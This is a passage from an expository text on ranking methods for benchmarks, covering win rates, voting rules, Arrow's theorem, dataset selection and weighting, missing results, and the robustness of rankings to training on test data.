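The change brings back the problem of averaging different metrics, which was why HELM had chosen the win rate. It may also make it easier to reach first place by training on the test data. Gordienko and colleagues found that this takes more datasets under the mean win rate than under the mean score. They held the set of competing models fixed, so their result doesn't cover a developer who enters extra models, which is easier to exploit under the mean win rate.

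Stanford does not use one ranking rule for all its leaderboards, since MedHELM sorts by win rate. Further changes may be few, since HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### When a fixed pool makes the dependence harmless

The ranking's dependence on the pool of solvers does little harm if the pool is fixed before anyone sees the results, no competitor can add extra entries to it, and the only question is how the solvers compare within it. Contests come closest to meeting these conditions.

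The MiniZinc Challenge scores programs with a form of Borda count, so each program's points depend on its rivals. The rules (MiniZinc, 2020) allow a developer to enter several variants of a program, but the organizers can reject variants that are not interesting enough, such as copies with different parameters, which limits the use of weakened variants. Two programs arrived after the results of the 2025 contest were final, so MiniZinc listed them without letting them affect the medals.

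Other solvers could still affect the order of two contestants in the 2025 contest, which scored some entries that could not win prizes, including versions of the optimization programs Gurobi, HiGHS and SCIP. If one of these often finished between two contestants, it could decide which received the better medal. No contestant could exploit this after seeing the results, but a different choice of extra entries might have produced a different order. Penalized average running time, the main measure in the 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition, avoids the problem because it uses only a solver's own results.

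A research paper rarely meets the conditions, since its authors usually choose the pool and often developed one of the solvers in it. A leaderboard that keeps accepting new models has no fixed pool, so a model can lose its lead even if its scores stay the same. The leaderboard's organizers could choose a permanent set of reference solvers and calculate every model's win rate against that set alone. New entries would then leave existing win rates unchanged, and readers could compare win rates across papers that used the same reference set. The choice of reference solvers would still affect the order, but developers couldn't change the order by submitting more models.

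Researchers can check how much the order depends on which solvers are included by removing each solver from the finished table in turn and re-ranking the rest, which requires no new experiments. In the running example, removing A leaves B ahead of C, and removing B leaves A ahead of C, as in the full table. Removing C, however, moves A ahead of B. A paper that reports B's lead on average rank should therefore also report that A won four of its seven direct comparisons with B.

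## Datasets as voters: cycles and Arrow's theorem

Adding C to the pool puts B ahead of A on average rank, but A beats B on four of the seven datasets regardless of which other solvers are in the pool. Researchers could therefore make rankings independent of the pool by comparing solvers only two at a time and ranking one above another if it wins on more datasets. This is majority voting, with the datasets as voters and the solvers as candidates. *Social choice theory*, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, covers this method and its alternatives.

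### Majority voting between pairs

A *Condorcet winner* is a solver that beats each of the others on a majority of datasets. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about majority voting in 1785. In the running example, A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by four datasets to three. B beats C by six to one, so the majority order is A, B, C.

Average rank puts B first because it adds up all the wins, and six of B's nine wins are against C. Majority voting records only which solver won each pair, so a 6–1 result counts the same as a 4–3 result. A comes first outright on more than half of the datasets, but the Borda count doesn't always rank such a solver first.

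A would lose its lead and tie with both rivals if the researchers dropped any one of datasets 1 to 4. Like average rank, majority voting also ignores the margin of each win. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting is easier to exploit by training on the test data than the mean win rate is.

### Cycles

Majority voting may not produce a ranking at all. The table shows invented accuracies for three solvers, X, Y and Z, on three datasets.

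| Solver | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Y | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| Z | 80 | 85 | 90 |

X beats Y on datasets 1 and 3, Y beats Z on datasets 1 and 2, and Z beats X on datasets 2 and 3. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, so whichever solver we put first, another beats it on two of the three datasets. All three solvers tie on both average rank and mean accuracy.

A cycle could mislead researchers who compare each new method only with the current best one. If the solvers appeared in the order Z, Y, X, each new paper could truthfully report a method that beats its predecessor on most datasets. A fourth paper could then reintroduce Z as an improvement on X.

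Liu, Gehrlein and colleagues (2019), in *Paradoxes in Numerical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms*, calculated how often cycles would occur if every order of the solvers were equally likely on each dataset. With three solvers and three datasets, cycles occur in 12 of 216 possible tables, or 5.6%. The rate approaches 8.8% as the number of datasets grows. It also rises with the number of solvers, exceeding 30% for six and 40% for eight. These figures count tables in which no solver wins all its comparisons, so they leave out cycles among weaker solvers.

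The null hypothesis of the Friedman test is also that all orders are equally likely. The percentages therefore describe solvers with no real differences, and Liu and colleagues warn against applying them to any particular set of problems. One strong solver makes a cycle at the top less likely, while solvers with opposite strengths and weaknesses can make one more likely.

Liu and colleagues also recommend using an odd number of datasets, because their calculated cycle rates are higher for even numbers. However, their formula for even numbers counts some ties as cycles. With two datasets, it gives a rate of 50%, but a true cycle is impossible because a solver must win on both datasets to have a majority.

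Liu and colleagues also found a cycle in real results. They ran three MATLAB optimization programs 50 times on each problem. On five problems, the genetic algorithm beat particle swarm optimization, which beat simulated annealing, which beat the genetic algorithm, each by three problems to two. They picked the problems to show that such paradoxes exist, so the example is not evidence of how common they are.

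On nine problems from the same experiment, simulated annealing had the most first places (four). Particle swarm optimization had only three, but it beat simulated annealing by five problems to four and the genetic algorithm by seven to two. Counting first places therefore ranks simulated annealing above particle swarm optimization, the Condorcet winner.

*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles when it ranked four language models under 45 scoring policies and treated each policy as a voter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three on a majority of the policies.

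### Arrow's theorem

Average rank always gives a ranking, but that ranking depends on which solvers are in the pool. Majority voting avoids this dependence but may not give a ranking at all. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three solvers and two datasets, no rule based only on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. The table lists his conditions in benchmark terms and gives, for each one, a rule that breaks it but meets the rest.

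| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark | Rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every possible combination of orders on the datasets | Majority voting, used only on tables without cycles |
| Coherent ranking | The result is a single ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on all tables |
| Pareto efficiency | A solver that beats another on every dataset ranks above it | Alphabetical order |
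| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two solvers depends only on which of them did better on each dataset | Average rank |
| No dictator | No single dataset always decides the overall order | Ranking by dataset 1 alone |

By Arrow's theorem, every ordinal rule breaks at least one of these conditions for some possible table or pair of tables. The theorem doesn't establish how common such tables are, and it can't show that a given benchmark has a problem. If A beats B on every dataset, for example, A has the better average rank regardless of which other solvers are in the pool.

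Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the scores themselves instead of ranks, so mean accuracy can give a coherent ranking in which the order of two solvers doesn't depend on which others are included. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimization algorithms, attributes this dependence to the use of relative ranks. Averaging scores, however, requires them to be comparable across datasets, and a dataset whose scores vary far more than the rest can come close to deciding the ranking alone, as a dictator does in Arrow's theorem.

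Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate the independence condition with nine datasets. The solvers finish in the same three orders as in the small table above, with X, Y, Z on four datasets, Y, Z, X on three, and Z, X, Y on two. X and Y tie with ten pairwise wins each, and Z has seven. Adding a fourth solver that often finishes between Y and X puts Y ahead, with 19 wins to X's 16 (the paper prints 17 for X, an error that doesn't affect the order). The majority results among the first three solvers stay the same, but they form a cycle in which X beats Y by 6–3, Y beats Z by 7–2, and Z beats X by 5–4.

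### Diversity and sensitivity in published benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt went on to measure how far real rankings could move. Their first measure, *diversity*, is 0 if every dataset ranks the solvers identically and close to 1 if the rankings are random. With *k* solvers, *n* datasets and $\chi_F^2$ as the Friedman statistic, their formula is equivalent to

$$1-\frac{\chi_F^2}{n(k-1)}.$$

The running example has a Friedman statistic of 2.0, so its diversity is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. High diversity may mean either that the datasets test different abilities or only that the solvers are too similar for the datasets to separate.

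The second measure, *sensitivity*, is the most that a search could alter the ranking through changes that should not matter. For ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top 20% of models by win rate, then searched for the subset of the remaining models that would most disturb that order when added to the pool. For cardinal benchmarks, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in each dataset with random ones. This shrinks all the gaps between models on a dataset by the same proportion, so the ranking on that dataset stays the same. In effect, they searched for the dataset weights that most change the order of the means.

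They applied the measures to seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, and the more diverse benchmarks tended to be more sensitive. For the cardinal benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 with sensitivity measured by the share of model pairs that swapped places, and 0.77 with sensitivity measured by the largest change in any model's rank. For the ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

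A leaderboard for openly released language models had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse 54% of its pairs. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search could reverse only 12% of its pairs. On the older GLUE benchmark, however, one model could still move 72% of the possible distance despite a diversity of only 0.16.

This relationship is partly a mathematical necessity, because neither kind of disturbance can change a ranking on which all datasets agree. The experiments add evidence about benchmarks between the extremes, but the eleven benchmarks behind the ordinal evidence are not very varied. Three are versions of HELM with the same number of models, and seven come from one project that tested 26 image generators. With 26 models, the top 20% is only about five, so the largest move in one of these benchmarks, half of the possible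 distance, was two places. The sensitivity figures also describe the worst case the search found, and new leaderboard entries will usually change the ranking less.

### When the voters are metrics

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which majority voting gives a coherent ranking. Their voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and the vote takes place within one dataset. Their findings therefore show how often metrics conflict, not how often datasets do.

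They studied 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. These are the same three orders as in the X, Y and Z table, so majority voting over these three criteria gives a cycle.

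The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of two others by average rank across the metrics. In world history, for example, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, although Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5.

These counts came from a search for failures, and 23 models form 1,771 groups of three, so a typical comparison is much less likely to contain a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 groups of models with 42 combinations of metrics on every subject, and majority voting gave a coherent ranking in 94% of cases, against 67% for random rankings.

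They describe three structures that rule out cycles. The best known is *single-peaked* rankings, where the solvers can be placed along a line so that each voter's preference falls as we move away from its favorite in either direction. The running example has this structure, with the solvers in the order A, B, C. A is the best solver on four datasets, B on two and C on one. The median of these seven favorites along the line is A, which is the Condorcet winner. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that majority voting never gives a cycle on single-peaked rankings with an odd number of voters.

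With three solvers, the condition means that at least one never comes last. B never comes last in the running example, but X, Y and Z each come last on one dataset.

The second structure, *group-separable* rankings, also needs an odd number of voters. Every group of three or more solvers must split into two parts so that each voter ranks one part entirely above the other, though voters may disagree about which part is better. The third structure requires that any two voters disagree about at most one pair of solvers.

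Metrics that measure nearly the same thing usually meet these conditions. With three versions of accuracy as voters, majority voting gave a coherent ranking in every case. With one version of accuracy and two measures of efficiency, it did so in 81% of cases. With two versions of accuracy and one measure of efficiency, it did so in 99.9% of cases, largely because the two accuracy metrics outvote efficiency whenever they agree, so efficiency has little influence on the ranking.

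The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a separate test on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, only four met any of the conditions, but 40 had a coherent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking contained a conflict. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the *Smith set*, the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside it. The Smith set was smaller than the full set of models on 18 of these 19 datasets.

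The same mathematics applies when datasets are the voters, but the rankings from 50 datasets are unlikely to all fit one line. Researchers can check for cycles directly from the $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise results, which takes little effort even for 100 solvers.

### Other voting rules

If the majority results contain a cycle, any full ranking contradicts at least one of them. The *Kemeny consensus* is the ranking that disagrees least with the rankings on the individual datasets. To measure disagreement, we count the pairs of solvers that the two rankings put in opposite order on each dataset, then add up the counts.

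In the running example, the ranking A, B, C has seven disagreements: three about A and B, three about A and C, and one about B and C. The ranking B, A, C has eight, so the Kemeny consensus is A, B, C. Average rank gave B, A, C, the closest ranking by squared differences in position.

On Zhang and Hardt's nine datasets, the Kemeny consensus is X, Y, Z with ten disagreements. It reverses the narrowest majority, Z's 5–4 win over X. If we remove Y, Z moves above X. So the Kemeny consensus also depends on the pool, as Arrow's theorem implies any such rule must.

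*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposed the Kemeny consensus for benchmarks of language systems. This method always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. It is also consistent, meaning that if two separate groups of datasets both put one solver above another, the combined datasets do too. But finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large table. A computer can still check every ranking of a small pool, since ten solvers have only about 3.6 million possible orders.

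In their experiments, Colombo and colleagues replaced the Kemeny consensus with the Borda count, which is much faster to compute. The Borda ranking has at most five times the minimum number of disagreements, but it isn't guaranteed to put a Condorcet winner first. In practice, they recommend the Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking by average rank.

A simulation tested this with 20 systems and 20 tasks, some of which had scores from a reversed ranking. Ranking by mean score gave a badly wrong order once two to five tasks were reversed, while a two-stage Borda count withstood about ten. The design favored ranks, because the average gaps between systems were at least as large on reversed tasks as on genuine ones, and the size of a gap affects only the mean.

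*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules and leaves the choice to the user. Two of them rely on majority results between pairs of solvers. *Copeland's rule* scores each solver by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. *Minimax* scores each solver only by its worst defeat, which is the largest number of datasets on which a rival that beat it by majority did better. Both rules choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the running example, A scores 2 under Copeland's rule, B scores 0 and C scores −2. Under minimax, A has no defeats, B's worst defeat is on four datasets and C's is on six.

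Rofin and colleagues compared these rules on the GLUE leaderboard, which had 30 entries. They started with two random entries, added the others one at a time, and counted how often adding an entry changed the order of those already ranked. The table gives the average count over 50 repetitions and the number of tied entries in the final ranking.

| Rule | Winner in the running example | Order changes on GLUE | Tied entries on GLUE |
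|---|---|---|---|
| First-place count | A | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda count | B | 8.0 | 0 |
| Copeland's rule | A | 2.8 | 6 |
| Minimax | A | 2.9 | 21 |

The Borda count separates all the entries but changes most often. Minimax is more stable but leaves 21 entries tied, so it is little use for ranking a whole leaderboard. Copeland's rule seems the best compromise of the four, though it cannot rank the solvers in a simple cycle. X, Y and Z each beat one rival and lose to another, so all three score 0. On the nine datasets, minimax separates them and chooses X, whose worst defeat is the narrowest.

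A *Baldwin* election repeatedly removes the solver with the lowest Borda count and recalculates the counts for the rest. In the running example it removes C, then B, so A wins. This rule also selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. But a solver that improves on one dataset can lose first place as a result, because its better score may change the order in which the others drop out.

The choice of rule changed the results considerably. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second by first-place count, because it had the best score on several tasks. SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner because the human baseline and a model called ERNIE tied with each other and neither lost to any other entry.

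These results also assume that all tasks have equal weight. Rofin and colleagues calculated that ten of the 22 entries on SuperGLUE could beat or tie every rival under some choice of weights. T5, a language model, could do so if two question-answering tasks each had half the weight and the other eight tasks had none.

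## Which datasets count: selection, missing results and training on the test

First-place counts, pairwise wins and average rank all weight every dataset equally. In the running example, A has four first places and B has two. If the researchers had left out any two of datasets 1 to 4, A and B would have two each, with no change to the scores on the remaining datasets. Leaving out just one dataset can erase B's lead on average rank. Without dataset 7, A and B both average 1.67, and without dataset 5 or dataset 6, A is ahead by 1.67 to 1.83.

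### One vote per dataset

Suppose dataset *j* has weight $w_j$ and the weights add up to 1. The weighted average rank of solver *i* is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j r_{ij}.$$

The ordinary average rank gives each of the $n$ datasets a weight of $1/n$. A dataset that the researchers leave out has a weight of zero, so choosing datasets is a way of choosing weights.

Giving every dataset equal weight makes sense if the datasets in the table are the only ones that matter and all matter equally, or if they are a random sample of the problems users will face. Few benchmarks meet either condition.

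The University of California, Riverside (UCR) maintains a widely used collection of datasets for testing time series classifiers. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) admit that the collection partly reflects its curators' hobbies and research interests, such as insects, anthropology and astronomy. It also favors data that were easy to obtain. The curators could turn pictures of leaves and fish into time series with a cheap scanner, but they had no access to a brain scanner. They accept every dataset that other researchers donate, but few researchers donate any. A win rate on the archive therefore estimates the chance of winning on problems like these, which may differ from the problems a hospital or a bank has.

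### Near-duplicate datasets

A near-copy of a dataset ranks the solvers in almost the same order as the original, so including both counts the same result twice. Adding two near-copies of dataset 1 to the running example would put A ahead of B on average rank, 1.67 to 1.78.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose that similar tasks share their weight. The benchmark's designer chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and a formula turns the distances into weights. In the simplest case, two datasets are either versions of the same task or unrelated. Suppose datasets 1 to 4 are versions of one task, datasets 5 and 6 are versions of another, and dataset 7 is a separate task. If each of the three tasks gets a third of the weight, the average ranks are 1.67 for B, 2.00 for C and 2.33 for A, so A falls from a close second place to last place.

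Real tasks can be similar to any degree, which makes sensible weights harder to define. We might want a cluster of near-copies to have the same total weight as a single task, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with another reasonable requirement, that nearly identical tasks should get nearly equal weights. In their example, one isolated task gets half the weight and a tight cluster of three tasks shares the other half. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one task, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. The third task then has twice the weight of its neighbors, however tight the cluster is. They therefore keep the requirement of nearly equal weights and otherwise require only that adding a near-copy has almost no effect on the weights of distant tasks.

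They leave the choice of distance measure to the user, and the right choice is not obvious. Shared data can be a poor guide to how similar two tasks are. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) tests image models on 19 tasks, and three of its datasets supply two tasks each. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that this gives extra weight to those images. One of the three datasets, CLEVR, supplies a task on counting objects and another on judging distance. The ranking of models on the distance task is negatively correlated with their ranking on the whole benchmark, so that task does not simply repeat the overall result.

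*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) tried counting each dataset once and giving each group of tasks equal weight. The resulting rankings agreed closely with the ranking by plain mean, so repeated datasets seem to have mattered little in this benchmark.

Another approach is to treat two datasets as similar if they rank the solvers in the same order. *Vygotsky Distance* (2024) proposes a measure of task similarity and suggests that benchmarks contain many almost identical tasks, which a smaller selection could replace. But two unrelated datasets may also rank the solvers the same way because one solver is better, and merging them would discard evidence of that. Researchers therefore also need to know where the datasets came from.

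### Choosing datasets that favor a solver

Dau and colleagues demonstrated the effect of selection with a deliberately bad method, which deletes the first quarter of every time series and classifies the rest with a standard distance measure. They reported results on 20 datasets from the archive, and the method beat the same measure applied to the full series on all 20. A sign test gives a p-value of about two in a million. On all 85 datasets then in the archive, the method won on only 19 and lost or drew on 66, counting a win only when its error rate was at least one percentage point lower. On one dataset its accuracy was 23 points lower.

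The 20 datasets were almost exactly the ones on which the method happened to win. The sign test assumes that researchers did not choose datasets by their results, which readers usually can't check. Researchers sometimes say that they lacked space to report more datasets, but Dau and colleagues note that a critical difference diagram or scatter plot can summarize any number of them in little space. Dau and colleagues accept other reasons for leaving datasets out, such as the time needed to run a slow algorithm, if researchers state them.

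Less extreme cases are common in forecasting, where papers typically use between three and six datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 methods on a collection of standard datasets and ranked them on every possible selection of those datasets. When four datasets were chosen to suit each method in turn, six of the 13 methods (46%) came first and ten (77%) reached the top three. With three datasets, seven came first and twelve reached the top three. With six datasets, ten still reached the top three.

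Two of the methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. A researcher could still choose as many as five datasets that together made Informer look like the best method, or as many as six that did so for TCN. On the full collection, the neural network NHITS and the classical method ETS had the best median ranks, and ETS was the more consistent of the two.

These figures show what a determined search could achieve, not how often honest researchers name the wrong winner. There are more than 700 ways to choose four datasets from the collection, and one favorable selection is enough to put a method among the six. Roque and colleagues estimate that researchers who test on only part of the collection cut their risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40% if they use six datasets instead of three.

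Dehghani and colleagues found similar effects on benchmarks for other kinds of model. They ranked about 55 language models by mean score on each of the 70 possible sets of four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set. In the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any single task. A second model won when the task of tracing paths in images was left out, and a third won when a task about nested lists of numbers was left out. All these rankings used average scores, so the problem is not specific to win counts.

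### When every choice is defensible

Researchers need not search for favorable datasets to get very different rankings. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalyzed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They varied four choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with fewer patients than the median |
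| Metric | Two measures of prediction quality |
| Failed runs | Four ways of filling in the missing scores |
| Summary | Mean, median, average rank or first-place count |

This gives 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and four others ranked as high as second. The remaining method, a baseline that ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

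Nießl and colleagues then imitated a researcher who changes one choice at a time and keeps the option that helps a favored method most. Eleven of the methods needed at most two changes to reach the best rank this procedure found for them. The choice of datasets and metric usually affected the rankings most. Replacing the mean with average rank or a first-place count usually mattered less, so a reader of a benchmark paper should check the list of datasets before the summary method.

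Choosing the datasets before running any solver prevents the results from influencing the selection. If testing on all of them is impractical, researchers can look for a smaller set that ranks existing solvers in the same order as the full collection, as *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) does. Such a set also reproduces any imbalance in the full collection's weights. Researchers can also leave out each dataset in turn, as we did at the start of this section, and report whether the leading solver changes.

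### Missing results and the normalized winning number

Comparisons based on published results often have gaps, because different papers test on different datasets. *A Cross-Benchmark Comparison of 87 Learning to Rank Methods* (Tax, Bockting and Hiemstra, 2015) collects scores on 20 datasets for 87 algorithms that learn to order search results. Most of the algorithms had scores on only a few of these datasets, so their raw counts of pairwise wins are not comparable.

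Let $d_{ij}$ be 1 if solver *i* has a score on dataset *j* and 0 otherwise. The *ideal winning number* is the number of comparisons available to the solver, which is the number of wins it would have if it beat every rival tested on the same datasets:

$$I_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{l\neq i}d_{ij}d_{lj}$$

The *normalized winning number* is the solver's number of wins in those comparisons divided by $I_i$. If the table is complete, $I_i=n(k-1)$, so the normalized winning number is the mean win rate.

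Tax and colleagues combined four metrics, so one dataset could supply up to four results for the same pair of algorithms. The table shows the algorithms they highlighted. The number of wins is the product of the other two columns.

| Algorithm | Normalized winning number | Ideal winning number | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.987 | 379 | 374 |
| LRUF | 0.978 | 460 | 450 |
| FSMRank | 0.759 | 482 | 366 |
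| FenchelRank | 0.731 | 505 | 369 |
| SmoothRank | 0.600 | 653 | 392 |
| ListNet | 0.495 | 931 | 461 |

ListNet has the most wins of the six, but it won fewer than half of its comparisons. LRUF won nearly all of its comparisons, but it had half as many as ListNet.

Ranking by the ratio alone would create the opposite problem. On one metric, LambdaNeuralRank has a ratio of 1.0 because it beat all its rivals on a single dataset. Tax and colleagues therefore report a *Pareto front*, the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both ratio and number of comparisons. The six algorithms in the table form this front. The researchers do not name a single best algorithm, so readers have to decide how much accuracy to trade for more evidence.

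The ideal winning number can overstate the evidence because it counts comparisons rather than datasets. An algorithm compared with 50 rivals on one dataset has the same number as one compared with five rivals on each of ten datasets, although the second was tested much more broadly. LRUF's results on one of the metrics come from one study that used three datasets. Tax and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic study could produce such results, and that researchers may publish results only for the datasets on which their method did well.

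### Easy rivals and easy datasets

The running example shows how much missing results can change the ratio. Suppose A has no results on some of the seven datasets, while B and C have results on all of them.

| Missing results | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 64% | 29% |
| A on datasets 5, 6 and 7 | 100% | 55% | 9% |
| A on datasets 1 to 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |

In the second row, A has results only on the datasets that suit it and wins all eight of its comparisons. In the third row, B's ratio rises from 64% to 90% although its scores are the same. B lost to A and beat C on datasets 1 to 4, so leaving out A's results there removes only losses for B. A normalized winning number is therefore fair only if the missing results are unrelated to how well the solvers would have done.

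Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, fill the gaps instead. For each dataset, they take every complete ranking that agrees with the available results and calculate how often each solver ranks above each of the others. A solver's Borda count is the sum of these shares. If X beat Y and nobody tested Z, then Z could be first, second or third. X beats Z in two of these three rankings and Y beats Z in one, so X gets 1.67 points, Z gets 1 and Y gets 0.33.

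This procedure in effect gives an untested solver the middle rank. A's figure in the second row of the table falls from 100% to 79%, and in the third row it rises from 0% to 29%. Both are closer to the 57% that A has with complete results. But missing results now lower a strong solver's score and raise a weak one's, so the developer of a below-average solver would benefit from not testing it.

### Averaging ranks from incomplete tables

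Missing results also cause a problem for average ranks, because first place among two solvers is a much smaller achievement than first place among six. Abdulrahman and Brazdil (2016), in *Effect of Incomplete Meta-dataset on Average Ranking Method*, give the example of an algorithm that ranks fourth of six on one dataset and first of two on another, for a plain average of 2.5. They weight each rank by $(N-1)/(N_{\max}-1)$, where $N$ is the number of algorithms with a result on the dataset and $N_{\max}$ is the number that could have one. The weights are 1 and 0.2, so the average becomes (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.2)/1.2, or 3.5.

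They tested this on 53 classification algorithms and 39 datasets by deleting results at random. For each dataset in turn, they ranked the algorithms using the other datasets, then measured how much performance a user would lose on the dataset left out by trying the algorithms in that order instead of choosing the best one immediately.

| Share of results deleted | Plain average rank | Weighted average rank |
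|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 2.31 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 2.51 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.47 |
| 95% | 2.36 | 1.80 |

Deleting 5% of the results nearly doubled the loss with the plain average, while the weighted version stayed fairly close to its original loss even with half of the results deleted. The weighted loss was lower with 5% deleted than with none, probably by chance, so differences of about 0.3 in this table mean little. The results were deleted at random, which is often not how results go missing in practice.

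The weighting does not fully solve the problem, because a rank of 2 looks good even when it means last of two. An algorithm ranked fifth of six on one dataset and last of two on another has a weighted average rank of 4.5, which is better than the 5 it would get from the first dataset alone. We can avoid this by replacing each rank with the share of rivals beaten. Weighting those shares by $N-1$ gives exactly the normalized winning number.

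How to treat a missing result also depends on why it is missing. If a solver crashed or ran out of time, leaving the dataset out would hide the failure, but if nobody ran the solver, there is no failure to penalize. The cancer study that Nießl and colleagues reanalyzed split each dataset repeatedly into training and test data. If a method failed on less than 20% of the splits, the study used the method's average score on the other splits, and otherwise gave it the score of random guessing.

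### Training on the test data

A developer can also improve a solver's position by training it on the test questions. Researchers often do a weaker version of this by looking at earlier test results and copying the settings of models that did well. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle's machine learning competitions that found no significant overfitting from repeated use of test sets. Direct training on the test data is a more serious concern for language models, because the leading developers do not publish their training data.

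Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to move a given model to the top of a leaderboard. They did this for each model in turn, giving it a perfect score on the chosen datasets and leaving all other scores unchanged. The table gives the median number of datasets needed, for all models and for the quarter with the highest mean scores. MMLU is the 57-subject exam, and BIG-Bench Hard is the set of 24 reasoning tasks.

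| Ranking rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 6.5 | 13 (54%) | 9 |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 9.5 | 12 (50%) | 10 |
| Majority voting | 29 (51%) | 18 | 12 (50%) | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 21 | 22 (92%) | 18 |

Under the mean win rate, a typical model would have to train on 78% of the MMLU subjects and 92% of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, compared with 28% and 54% under the mean score. This is an advantage of summaries based on ranks.

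The difference arises because one dataset can add a lot to a mean score. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of five points over the 57 subjects, or 285 points in total. If it scores 40% on each of its five weakest subjects, perfect scores on those would add 300 points and put it first. Suppose also that the model ranks tenth of 22 on every subject and the leader always ranks first. The leader then has nine more wins per subject, or 513 in total. A perfect score on one subject gives the model nine more wins and takes one from the leader, which closes the gap by only ten. To overtake the leader on wins, the model would have to train on 52 of the 57 subjects.

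Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count. This hardness offers little protection in practice, because they solved the problem exactly for every model on both leaderboards, and the whole analysis took less than two hours on a laptop.

### What the advantage depends on

Training on the test data is especially effective under the mean if it produces perfect scores, as the study assumes. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partway, and may lower scores on other tasks. Small gains could help the developer more under the win rate than under the mean, because a one-point gain can move a model past many rivals if their scores are close together. The study did not test this.

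Part of the difference also comes from how much room the models have to improve. For each rule, Gordienko and colleagues divided the number of datasets needed by a reference value that reflects how much the model can improve. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median ratio is 0.92 for the mean win rate and 0.81 for the mean score, a much smaller gap than the one between 92% and 54%. On MMLU, the ratios are 0.90 and 0.57.

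Under every rule, models that are already strong can reach first place by training on fewer datasets, and their developers have the most to gain from it. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 0.5% of the models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under the mean win rate, compared with 1.0% under the mean score and 0.3% under majority voting. The mean win rate is therefore not always the hardest rule to exploit for models near the top.

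The analysis also assumes a fixed pool, so it does not cover developers who enter extra models.

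## Summaries that keep the size of differences

In the running example, A beats C by two points on each of datasets 1 to 4, and C beats A by 30 points on dataset 7. The two solvers are two places apart on all five datasets, so average rank counts the five gaps equally. A summary that uses the margins has to set how much a gap on one dataset counts relative to a gap on another. The methods below differ mainly in how they weight the gaps, and they do not all rank the same solver first.

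### Means, medians and trimmed means

The mean weights differences in the simplest way, counting a point of accuracy the same on every dataset. It puts C first, and the order doesn't depend on which other solvers are included. However, the mean requires a common metric across datasets, and here C comes first only because of dataset 7.

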